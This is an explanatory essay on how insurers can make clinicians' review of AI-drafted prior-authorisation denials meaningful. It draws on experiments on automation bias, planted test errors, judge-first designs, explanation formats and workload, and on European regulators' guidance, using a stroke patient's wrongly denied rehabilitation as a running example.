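An experiment with teaching videos shows how such a test can work and where it can go wrong. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 videos on ten criteria, first on their own and then while seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts to verify the AI's output because it could be wrong, but did not mention the altered scores.

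The researchers later discarded eight of the 34 planted errors because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. An insurer that skipped this check would blame some reviewers for approving reasonable decisions. Independent clinicians should therefore agree on the right answer before the insurer adds a planted draft to the test.

The experts flagged 44% of the valid planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, so they could tell good output from bad to some extent but let more than half of the errors pass. They revised their own scores only slightly more often after a wrong AI score (21%) than after a right one (17%), so their doubts did not reliably lead them to change their scores. An insurer should therefore count corrected decisions as well as expressions of concern.

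The catch rate also depends on which errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may behave differently, but an insurer that planted only wrong dates and misquoted criteria could report a high catch rate while its reviewers missed every fall left out of a draft. It should report a separate rate for each type of error. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the same doubt applies to errors planted in drafts.

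The ICO's draft criteria apply to every decision, but even a high catch rate measures only the team's overall performance. Reviewers who caught 90% of planted errors in March could still have approved the stroke patient's denial in April without opening her file.

### Testing staff without harming patients

A denial planted to test reviewers must never reach a patient. If an insurer alters the draft for a live claim, it has to intercept the decision after the reviewer signs it, and a single failure to do so would deny somebody care. Closed cases are safer. The insurer can remove the patient's identity from an old file, change the dates and put it in the queue with a new draft. The main drawback is then the time reviewers spend. Fifty such cases at twelve minutes each take ten hours, so real patients wait a little longer.

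The test also involves deceiving the staff. An insurer can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that some drafts are tests, without saying which, and by promising not to discipline anyone over the results. Individual scores would be nearly worthless anyway, because so few errors give an imprecise estimate. A reviewer who catches one of five planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 20%, with a confidence interval from about 4% to 62%.

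Telling reviewers about the planted cases may make them more alert, so the measured rate could be higher than it was before the test. It will be higher still if they learn to recognise the planted cases, for example because an old file mentions a drug that doctors no longer prescribe, or because the hospital has no record of the patient when they call. Reviewers will also tell each other what they have noticed. The insurer can ask them afterwards which cases they thought were tests, and should distrust the results if they guess much better than chance.

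Companies face the same difficulty when they send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The ICO has warned that staff may become complacent or disengaged if an organisation repeats such exercises too often, and suggests combining them with other measures. For insurers, the natural addition is blind re-review. Reviewers cannot recognise those cases in advance, because the insurer chooses them only after the reviewers have finished.

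## Why do reviewers miss errors, and which changes help?

If an insurer plants a wrong draft and its reviewers approve it, the insurer learns that something is wrong but not what to change. The stroke patient's reviewer may have anchored on the word "deny", trusted a summary that left out her fall, or run out of time. Or he may have found the fall but decided that raising it wasn't worth an argument with his manager. Each cause needs a different remedy.

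Two European regulators have drawn up lists of remedies. The EDPS described common causes of failed oversight in its 2025 report and condensed its advice into a checklist in 2026. The checklist is meant to help EU institutions assess themselves, not to serve as a formal test of compliance. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote guidance for organisations in all sectors. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, dates from March 2025. The authority published the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, so some details of the draft may have changed.

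The table pairs each cause with its main remedy. "Judgement" means that the support for a remedy comes from general reasoning or experience elsewhere, though someone may have tested it.

| Why the reviewer misses the fall | Remedy | Basis for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| He sees "deny" before he reads the file | Record his own decision first | Experiments with mixed results |
| He reads only the model's summary | Page links, the full file, evidence against the draft | Experiments for easy checking; judgement for the rest |
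| The reasons persuade him | Present the reasons differently, or later | One experiment on formats; judgement on timing |
| He has too little time | Limit cases per shift | Some evidence on time pressure; judgement on the limit |
| Disagreeing takes more work than agreeing | Equal effort for both | One large experiment, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| He fears blame | Protect his authority to disagree | Real cases of the problem; judgement on the remedy |
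| Wrong drafts are rare | Planted errors, a second reviewer | Practice in other fields; judgement |

### Seeing the answer first

A summary has more influence on people who read it before the material it summarises. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and other users' reviews, then rated their attitude and their intention to buy. The summary moved their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Shopping is very different from claims review, but the result suggests that an insurer should show its reviewers the file before the draft.

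A further option is to have the reviewer record a decision and a reason before the draft appears. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's output alongside the image, while the others had to enter a provisional diagnosis before they could see the output.

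The radiologists who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it, and in those cases they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They spent no more time on their cases, but they found the AI less useful. Judging first protected them from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. That is encouraging for emergencies, but it may not apply to requests that look routine, such as one for seven more days of rehabilitation.

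Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. A second study found only a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no difference. Participants in the Buçinca experiment also often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

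A trial with a language model slightly favoured showing the AI's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the model from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered alone and then consulted it scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its opinion. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who had the model from the start did significantly better, by about 9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

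This result is little evidence of how doctors handle wrong drafts. The model scored at least 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured what doctors lose by seeing good advice late. Even so, recording a judgement first does not fully protect doctors from bad suggestions. Consulting the model lowered the judge-first doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised them in 52.

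Judging first took about a minute longer per case in this trial, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it took about a minute and a half longer. The extra step did not put doctors off the tool, since 95% of the judge-first group said they would use it in their daily work, but people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already.

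Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answers anchored the model's, even though the researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. An insurer that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the model finish its draft without access to the reviewer's notes, because otherwise the model may repeat the reviewer's view and the reviewer may mistake this for confirmation.

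Whether reviewers should judge each case before seeing the draft depends partly on how good the drafts are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft denials are wrong, and judging first raises the share that reviewers catch from 30% to 60%. They then correct 15 more wrong denials. If judging first also leads them to overturn another 2% of the 950 correct denials, they approve 19 more requests that the policy does not cover. Total errors rise by four, but 15 more patients get care they were entitled to, and most people would probably accept that.

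For the stroke patient, the reviewer has to base his first judgement on her file. If he bases it on the model's summary, he will write "deny" for the same reason the model did. Judging first therefore takes much longer in insurance than in the experiments, where participants had an X-ray or a short written case. Reading her 140 pages takes well over two hours, which drafting is supposed to save. An insurer could limit judging first to denials on medical grounds, or to a random share of them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a modest version in which a reviewer makes several decisions before the algorithm does, and the organisation compares the two.

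### Questions that force a pause

A less demanding option is to show the draft but make the reviewer answer a question about it before he can approve it. For the stroke patient, the question might be "What does this denial assume?" A good answer would be that nothing since the last therapy note has made it unsafe for her to go home. If the reviewer took that assumption seriously, he would open the nursing notes to check it.

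The evidence that asking reviewers questions about an AI's plan helps them catch errors is weak. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions. They conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most. But the assumptions group accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts only when compared with the group that considered changed steps. Its difference from the group without questions was not significant. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The two analyses point in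 opposite directions, and an insurer should not base a review process on either.

Participants also found the question about changed steps more helpful, although the group that was asked it accepted the most flawed drafts. Reviewers' opinions are therefore a poor way to choose between such questions.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that designs of this kind reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also reports that three such measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in a study closer to insurance, where 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

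Reviewers sometimes need to find out more before they approve or reject a draft. A reviewer who wonders how the stroke patient manages at night, for example, could hold the case and telephone the hospital. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are less willing to admit uncertainty once an AI has given an answer, even a wrong one. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ when it is usually right. As a precaution, an insurer could make "hold and ask" as prominent on the screen as "approve", though this recommendation is a matter of judgement.

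### A summary with something missing

An obvious improvement is to link each statement in the draft to the page it came from. If the draft says that the patient walked steadily with a frame on day 11, one click should open the therapy note that recorded it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Page links can make checking the draft easier than starting from scratch.

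Links don't help reviewers catch omissions. No link leads to the omitted material on page 96, so a reviewer who follows every link may become more confident without learning what the draft left out.

Reviewers can miss errors even when the source that reveals them is easy to check. In the experiment with 2,784 people mentioned earlier, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked participants to check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports shown on the same screen. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could see only by applying the task's rules. An insurance reviewer with the file beside the draft would likewise be more likely to spot a misquoted therapy score than to question whether good progress with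 a walking frame makes it safe for the patient to go home.

To expose omissions, the screen would have to show what the draft did not use. It could list the parts of the file the draft doesn't cite, such as "nursing notes, days 9 to 13". The insurer could also run a separate search for evidence against the denial, such as falls, confusion, infections or anything else that affects safety at home. That search might well have found the nurse's note, but if it missed the note, the reviewer would see "no contrary evidence found", which is worse than seeing no message. Both suggestions are based on judgement.

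Too much information can overwhelm a reviewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns against giving reviewers too little data or too much, and against colours that could bias them, such as a red risk score. It also wants reviewers to be free to look beyond the algorithm's data. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the human assessor notices that the employee had a dentist appointment. In the stroke patient's case, this freedom would allow the reviewer to call the ward.

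One item on the EDPS checklist could work against this by recommending that the interface mask sensitive data the reviewer does not strictly need. Masking protects privacy, but whoever configures the system has to decide in advance what reviewers need, and could easily class overnight nursing notes as unnecessary for a decision about therapy.

### Reasons that persuade

A language model can justify a wrong denial as fluently as a right one. Insurers control how the model presents its reasons, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format affects radiologists' accuracy. In the study, 101 American radiologists reviewed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the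 third a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points above those without AI and 7 above those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. According to the paper, this was because they could better judge when the model was wrong.

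The figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support that. They show more clearly that the list did harm. Radiologists followed the list's leading suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors.

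The formats also differed in how often the model was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the bare answer, and 65% for the first item on the list. Among cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The advantage remained under a different adjustment for the model's accuracy. The study used only 20 cases, so the comparisons of wrong diagnoses involve only a few cases per format.

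Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. A denial letter with four numbered grounds could have the same effect, though the study did not test letters. Short, simple explanations can also mislead reviewers. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians made less accurate choices when given wrong antidepressant recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations.

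An insurer could instead have the model list the evidence it did and did not consider for each criterion. It could also withhold the letter until the reviewer has decided, as Anthropic's template does. The reviewer would then not read a finished argument for denial before deciding. These changes cost almost nothing, but they leave the recommendation in place, and the experiment on formats does not show how much they would help. An insurer can't settle the matter by asking its staff either, because the radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful.

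### Time and quotas

Performance targets can weaken human review, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed between 2016 and 2019. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, according to the EDPS.

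The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift, but gives no number, and proposes that people have no other duties while reviewing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. It recommends working through the process with reviewers to see how long they need.

For claims like the stroke patient's, an insurer might require a reviewer to read at least everything the hospital recorded in the last few days. If that comes to 30 pages and he reads a page a minute, he could handle 16 cases in an eight-hour shift without breaks, instead of 40. The insurer would need two and a half times as many reviewers for the same number of cases, a large expense that makes a cap hard to adopt.

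There is some evidence that time matters. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, participants who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors, after adjustment for other differences, but also changed more correct figures. The researchers didn't assign participants to work slowly, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful. A workload cap gives conscientious reviewers time to find page 96, but it doesn't make bored reviewers use that time to check.

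### When disagreeing takes more work

The stroke patient's reviewer can approve the denial with one click, but has to build his own case to overturn it. Beck and colleagues isolated this difference in an experiment by randomly assigning participants either to type in the correct figure when they rejected one or just to mark it as wrong.

Reviewers who had to supply the right figure corrected fewer errors, but they also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra effort seems to have discouraged both justified and unjustified disagreement.

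An insurer that makes disagreement easier should therefore expect more overturned denials, but not necessarily better decisions overall. It may still want the change, since wrong refusals usually do more harm than wrong approvals. To equalise the effort, the model could prepare an approval letter as well as a denial, so that either takes one click. Or the reviewer could have to cite a page from the file for whichever decision he makes. The second method seems better for the stroke patient, since the first still lets the reviewer decide without opening the notes. If the log of overrides that the ICO recommends requires a written reason only for overrides, it also makes accepting the model's draft easier than rejecting it.

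Practical obstacles can also stop reviewers from correcting errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who immediately sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the system. The EDPS checklist calls for override buttons that are easy to reach.

### Fear of blame

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recounts that their handbook said the system recorded every change, and that a trainer warned them the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned changes and that advisers had too much work. Fear was one of several causes, and nobody can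 say how much it contributed.

Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect without any threat. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests before fairness. As a hypothetical example of such interests in insurance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a claims intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

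The remedies are mostly organisational. The EDPS checklist includes written authority to override, the power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, and an analysis of root causes after a failure. The Dutch authority recommends that employers not punish reviewers for mistakes but still assess the quality of their work. It recognises that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. An insurer could reduce that effect by checking approved drafts as often as overturned ones, so that reviewers don't attract extra scrutiny by disagreeing with the model.

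Several respondents to the Dutch consultation asked how an organisation can avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process, according to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). In the stroke patient's case, the model omitted the fall and a manager allowed twelve minutes to find it, so disciplining the reviewer would not change the model or the time limit.

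Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in a study by Beck and colleagues. Half of the participants were told they would receive the bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. It was only 75 pence, so a larger one might have worked.

### When nearly every draft is right

A reviewer who has approved 500 sound drafts in a row will find it hard to read the next one with suspicion. Airport screeners have the same problem because they hardly ever see a real weapon. Some X-ray machines therefore insert fake threats into the scans of real bags at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS presents this as a model for people who oversee automated decisions. Its checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, provided they don't impair the reviewers' work or affect anyone's case.

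Planted drafts can therefore train reviewers as well as measure their catch rate. Feedback on the planted errors may matter more than exposure to them. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, and found no difference in how well participants checked the next seven. The EDPS says research has shown that people have less automation bias after they encounter a system's failures in training. If an insurer plants a draft that omits the fall, it should show the reviewer afterwards what was on page 96 and where he could have found it.

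The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests other ways to interrupt routine, including asking reviewers control questions and regularly requiring them to decide cases without the algorithm. How managers talk about the system may matter too, so the authority advises against training that presents an algorithm as infallible.

A second reviewer is the most expensive remedy. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first decision, from a parallel one, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. If two reviewers each independently caught a third of the wrong drafts, together they would catch about 56%. But their misses would not be independent if both relied on a summary that omitted the fall. In a sequential check, the second reviewer would also see a colleague's signature on the denial,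 which is another reason to approve it.

The parallel version is better suited to catching omissions, especially if one reviewer works from the file and never sees the draft. The EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, along with a procedure for settling disagreements. But two reviewers with 12 minutes each use as much staff time as one with 24, and one person with 24 minutes and instructions to start with the nursing notes might do better than two who start with the summary.

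### A model that may approve but never draft a denial

An insurer could avoid several of these problems by using the model only to approve requests. If the model finds that a request meets the criteria, it approves the request or drafts an approval. If not, it passes the file to a clinician without a recommendation, reasons or a letter. Germany's rule for insurance claims and Medicare's WISeR pilot already include parts of this design, but the pilot's rule does not by itself stop the clinician from seeing the software's negative result.

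In the stroke patient's case, the reviewer would receive her file and the insurer's criteria, without a "deny from day 14" to anchor on or a polished argument to accept. To refuse the seven days, he would have to find and write down the grounds himself, so denial would take more work than approval.

The design could also give reviewers more time for each request. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and allows twelve minutes to review each, or 200 hours in total. If the model approves 850 without a reviewer, the same staff could spend 80 minutes on each of the remaining 150. But the insurer could instead dismiss most of the staff and still allow only twelve minutes per review.

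The experiments on order, reflection and explanations did not test this design, so the case for it rests on judgement, and it leaves several problems unsolved. The reviewer would know that the model had not approved any file in his queue, and might treat that as a recommendation to deny. A partial solution, from the Dutch authority's draft, is to mix in random cases that the algorithm did not select. If the model would have approved 50 of every 200 files in the queue, the reviewer could infer less from a file being there.

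The reviewer can also still miss important facts. If the model still supplies a neutral-looking summary, the summary may leave out the fall. Without a summary, the reviewer has to search 140 pages himself, and if he is tired he can overlook one line on page 96. A reviewer under pressure might also paste the file into another chatbot and ask it to write the denial, which would bring back the draft without the insurer's knowledge.

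Nobody would routinely check the approvals, and some would be wrong. Most of these errors would cost the insurer money, but a few could expose patients to treatment they did not need, so the insurer would have to check a sample of approvals. The insurer could also make the model stricter at any time, which would send more patients into a slower queue even though the model drafted no denials.

The rule also needs to define approval. A model that may not draft a denial could still approve three of the stroke patient's seven days and close the request. She would then lose the other four days without a clinician looking at her file, unless the insurer treats every partial approval as a denial of the rest.

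## Could requiring a human reviewer make decisions worse?

People who propose remedies such as longer reviews and planted errors assume that it is better to have a person review a claim than not. Critics doubt this because a reviewer may lend credibility to a bad system or make a good system's answers worse. Defenders reply that a human reviewer offers something that accuracy doesn't measure. Others take the middle view that insurers should automate openly and give people a strong right to contest the result.

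### A false sense of security

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight that most of them call for. The policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors "shirk accountability" for the harm these systems cause, while frontline staff take the blame.

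Suppose a newspaper discovers that an insurer's model omits patients' falls from its summaries. The insurer can answer that a clinician signed every denial, instead of having to defend the model itself. It then has less reason to fix the summaries, and the clinician who had twelve minutes to read the stroke patient's 140 pages has to explain the mistake.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong if it means they never catch a machine's errors, since the call workers in Allegheny County caught many. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned if they could not promise a human check. But insurers do use reviewers as reassurance. In Becker's *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'*, the industry association AHIP answers concerns about AI in prior authorisation partly by saying that a licensed clinician reviews denials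 that involve clinical factors. That may be true, and the reviews may be careful, but AHIP could say the same thing if they were not. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls this risk "compliance washing".

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

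A public health fund that wanted a model to draft denials could gather evidence from closed files for which independent clinicians had agreed on the right answer. It would compare reviewers working alone, the model working alone, and reviewers working with the model's drafts. If the reviewers with drafts missed as many falls as the model did, the fund could not present them as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, justify full automation, or keep the model out of these decisions. Levitina also proposes that organisations assess reviewers' competence and performance.

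A private insurer has no electorate, so approval by an insurance regulator would be the nearest substitute. Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how far current practice is from Green's sequence. In *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, Bair (2026) discusses what the pilot must demonstrate and warns that poorly used prior authorisation can create inequities that are hard to see and harder to reverse. The pilot was already handling real requests when the article appeared in June. A pilot is a reasonable way to gather evidence, but a test on closed files would have put no patient's care at risk.

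### When the person lowers accuracy

Green's reviewers change too little. Reviewers can also do damage by changing drafts that were right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for decisions between fixed options, such as approving or denying a claim.

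People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

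The results varied widely between experiments, and few of the systems were language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (−0.35). The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so the loss may not have grown. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been lucky. The researchers checked only 30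 papers by hand at each stage.

In some individual studies, people assisted by a model were much less accurate than the model alone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases and scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people detecting lies with help from a 90% accurate model were right only 76% of the time.

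Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that people added little to the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The model answered 68.9% of a varied set of questions correctly. Choosing between its answer and people's answers according to their confidence raised this to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even picking the correct answer every time one of them had it would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two likeliest answers made people more accurate, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They were not significantly better at rejecting wrong ones. The participants were recruited online, and a clinician reading a rehabilitation file would know more about the subject than they did.

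Human involvement can sometimes improve decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes question-answering teams of people and two AIs that got 81.7% right, compared with slightly more than a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on the team. People overruled both AIs in only 7.7% of final answers, so they mostly helped by choosing between the AIs' answers. An insurance reviewer who receives only one draft can't help in this way.

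### A trial with court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment most like the review of a drafted denial. When someone in Los Angeles does not respond to a debt collection lawsuit, the collector can ask the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys check the file, which averages about 55 pages, in roughly four minutes. In the experiment, 66 law students checked such files against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per file. Some saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the passages it relied on.

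Across the seven requirements, the students with recommendations were right about 94% of the time on average, compared with 88% for those without and 93% for the model alone. They took about a quarter less time than the students without recommendations. Their small advantage over the model was not statistically significant. They caught most of the model's mistakes, but followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right.

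This is encouraging for drafted decisions, but the students had to answer a fixed list of questions, so a missing document showed up as a requirement without evidence. The summary in the stroke patient's draft leaves out her fall, and nothing in it would show a reviewer that something is missing.

Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 default judgments that the court had already granted, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. Overworked people had missed these serious errors while working without a model, so a drafting system could improve on their work without being perfect.

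*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model that helps explain why results differ so much. A perfectly rational person who combines his own evidence with the AI's does at least as well as either alone, and does better unless the AI already has all of his evidence. But real people may treat overlapping evidence as independent. The stroke patient's reviewer does this if he counts the summary and the therapy notes as two confirmations, even though the AI wrote the summary from the notes. When people make this mistake, a more capable AI can make the person and the AI less accurate together. If the reviewer phones the ward, he may learn something the AI never had.

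A claims reviewer who sees only draft denials can lower overall accuracy without leaving any patient worse off, apart from the delay. He can only uphold a denial or grant the request, so he cannot create a wrong denial. If he overturns a correct one, the insurer pays for care that the policy doesn't cover. Patients could be worse off if he also reviewed draft approvals, or if the insurer used a less reliable model because it expected him to catch the errors.

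### The industry's case for fewer wrongful denials

Insurers and their suppliers argue that AI-supported review already wrongly refuses fewer people than the old process did. Brian Covino, whose company, Cohere Health, sells such a system, makes the most specific version of this argument. He told Medical Economics that the company's own audits found its models more accurate than people, that its prompts had cut missing-information problems by 30% to 40%, and that denial rates had fallen.

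The explanation is plausible, and *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports something similar at a public funding body. After its reviewers began using a language model, they sent applicants fewer requests for clarification, and a smaller share of applicants appealed. But the paper only compared results before and after the model was introduced, so other changes could have contributed. In a test on reimbursement claims, reviewers using the system could also skip manual validation for about 76% of field checks, so they worked faster partly because they checked less.

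Covino's figures come from the company's internal audits, and a lower denial rate does not show that the remaining denials are right. RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization* (2025), an article on AHIP's commitments, reports a 93.6% approval rate for Medicare Advantage requests, but that does not show it either. The AMA, the American doctors' association, takes the opposite view, that insurers' growing use of AI may speed up inappropriate denials. In its survey, 61% of doctors were concerned that AI was increasing denials. The survey measures opinions, and doctors have a financial interest too, because insurers pay them for the care in dispute.

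Insurers could probably settle much of this themselves. In a regulators' survey described by the Kansas Legislative Research Department, 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI for prior authorisation approvals. Those already using it could have independent clinicians check a random sample of denials from before and after the change.

Even if Covino is right, the argument supports using AI to read documents, request missing ones and approve clear cases, but it does not show that a clinician should start from a drafted denial. Covino insists that AI is "never used to deny care". Keeping that promise would make decisions less accurate if models were also better than clinicians at deciding whom to refuse, but Covino does not argue that they are.

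### What a person offers besides accuracy

Many people would want a person to decide whether they can stay in hospital, even if software were slightly more accurate. Lazcoz and de Hert connect Europe's rules on automated decisions with a fear of dehumanisation. The legal scholar Daniel Solove illustrated that fear with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man is at the mercy of an authority he cannot reason with. In the preparatory work for the EU's 1995 data protection directive, Lazcoz and de Hert find that human intervention was meant to let people contest decisions and to keep organisations responsible for them.

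A reviewer who follows the draft does not hear from the patient. Even a careful reviewer may know her only through what the hospital wrote, and she cannot tell him about her fall unless he calls. The Nevada referees give people much more opportunity to speak, because they hold a hearing before they see a draft. Most insurance patients get their first real chance to be heard on appeal.

The reviewer's signature does give the patient someone to hold answerable, at least formally. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on clinical AI, argues that patients should also be able to understand the reasons for a decision, have it meaningfully reconsidered, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. If her doctor calls the reviewer and he can only read out the model's reasons, his signature is of little use to her. The insurer remains responsible for the denial whether or not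 he signs it.

Discretion matters in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the stroke patient has not fallen and could safely continue therapy in a nursing facility, but no facility nearby has a bed until day 17. The insurer's criteria treat her as ready to leave on day 14, and the draft applies them correctly. A sensible person would pay for the three days in between, but a reviewer who follows the draft will not, and one who has authority only to apply the criteria cannot. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment, as the Kentucky bail decisions showed, so the insurer would need to monitor how reviewers used it.

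### Automating openly

If nobody will assess the draft, the insurer could say so. Levitina wants organisations to tell people in every case about automation and how far a person took part. The stroke patient's letter would then say that software had refused the extra days, that no clinician had read her file, and that one would read it if she called. Levitina also argues that the final decision on a challenge cannot logically rest with another automated system, which rules out having the model reject the patient's appeal.

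Openness would give her a reason to mention the fall. It could also free up staff time. If 115 of every 1,000 patients contested their denials, in line with the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, staff could spend an hour and three quarters on each challenge instead of the twelve minutes they used to spend on every denial.

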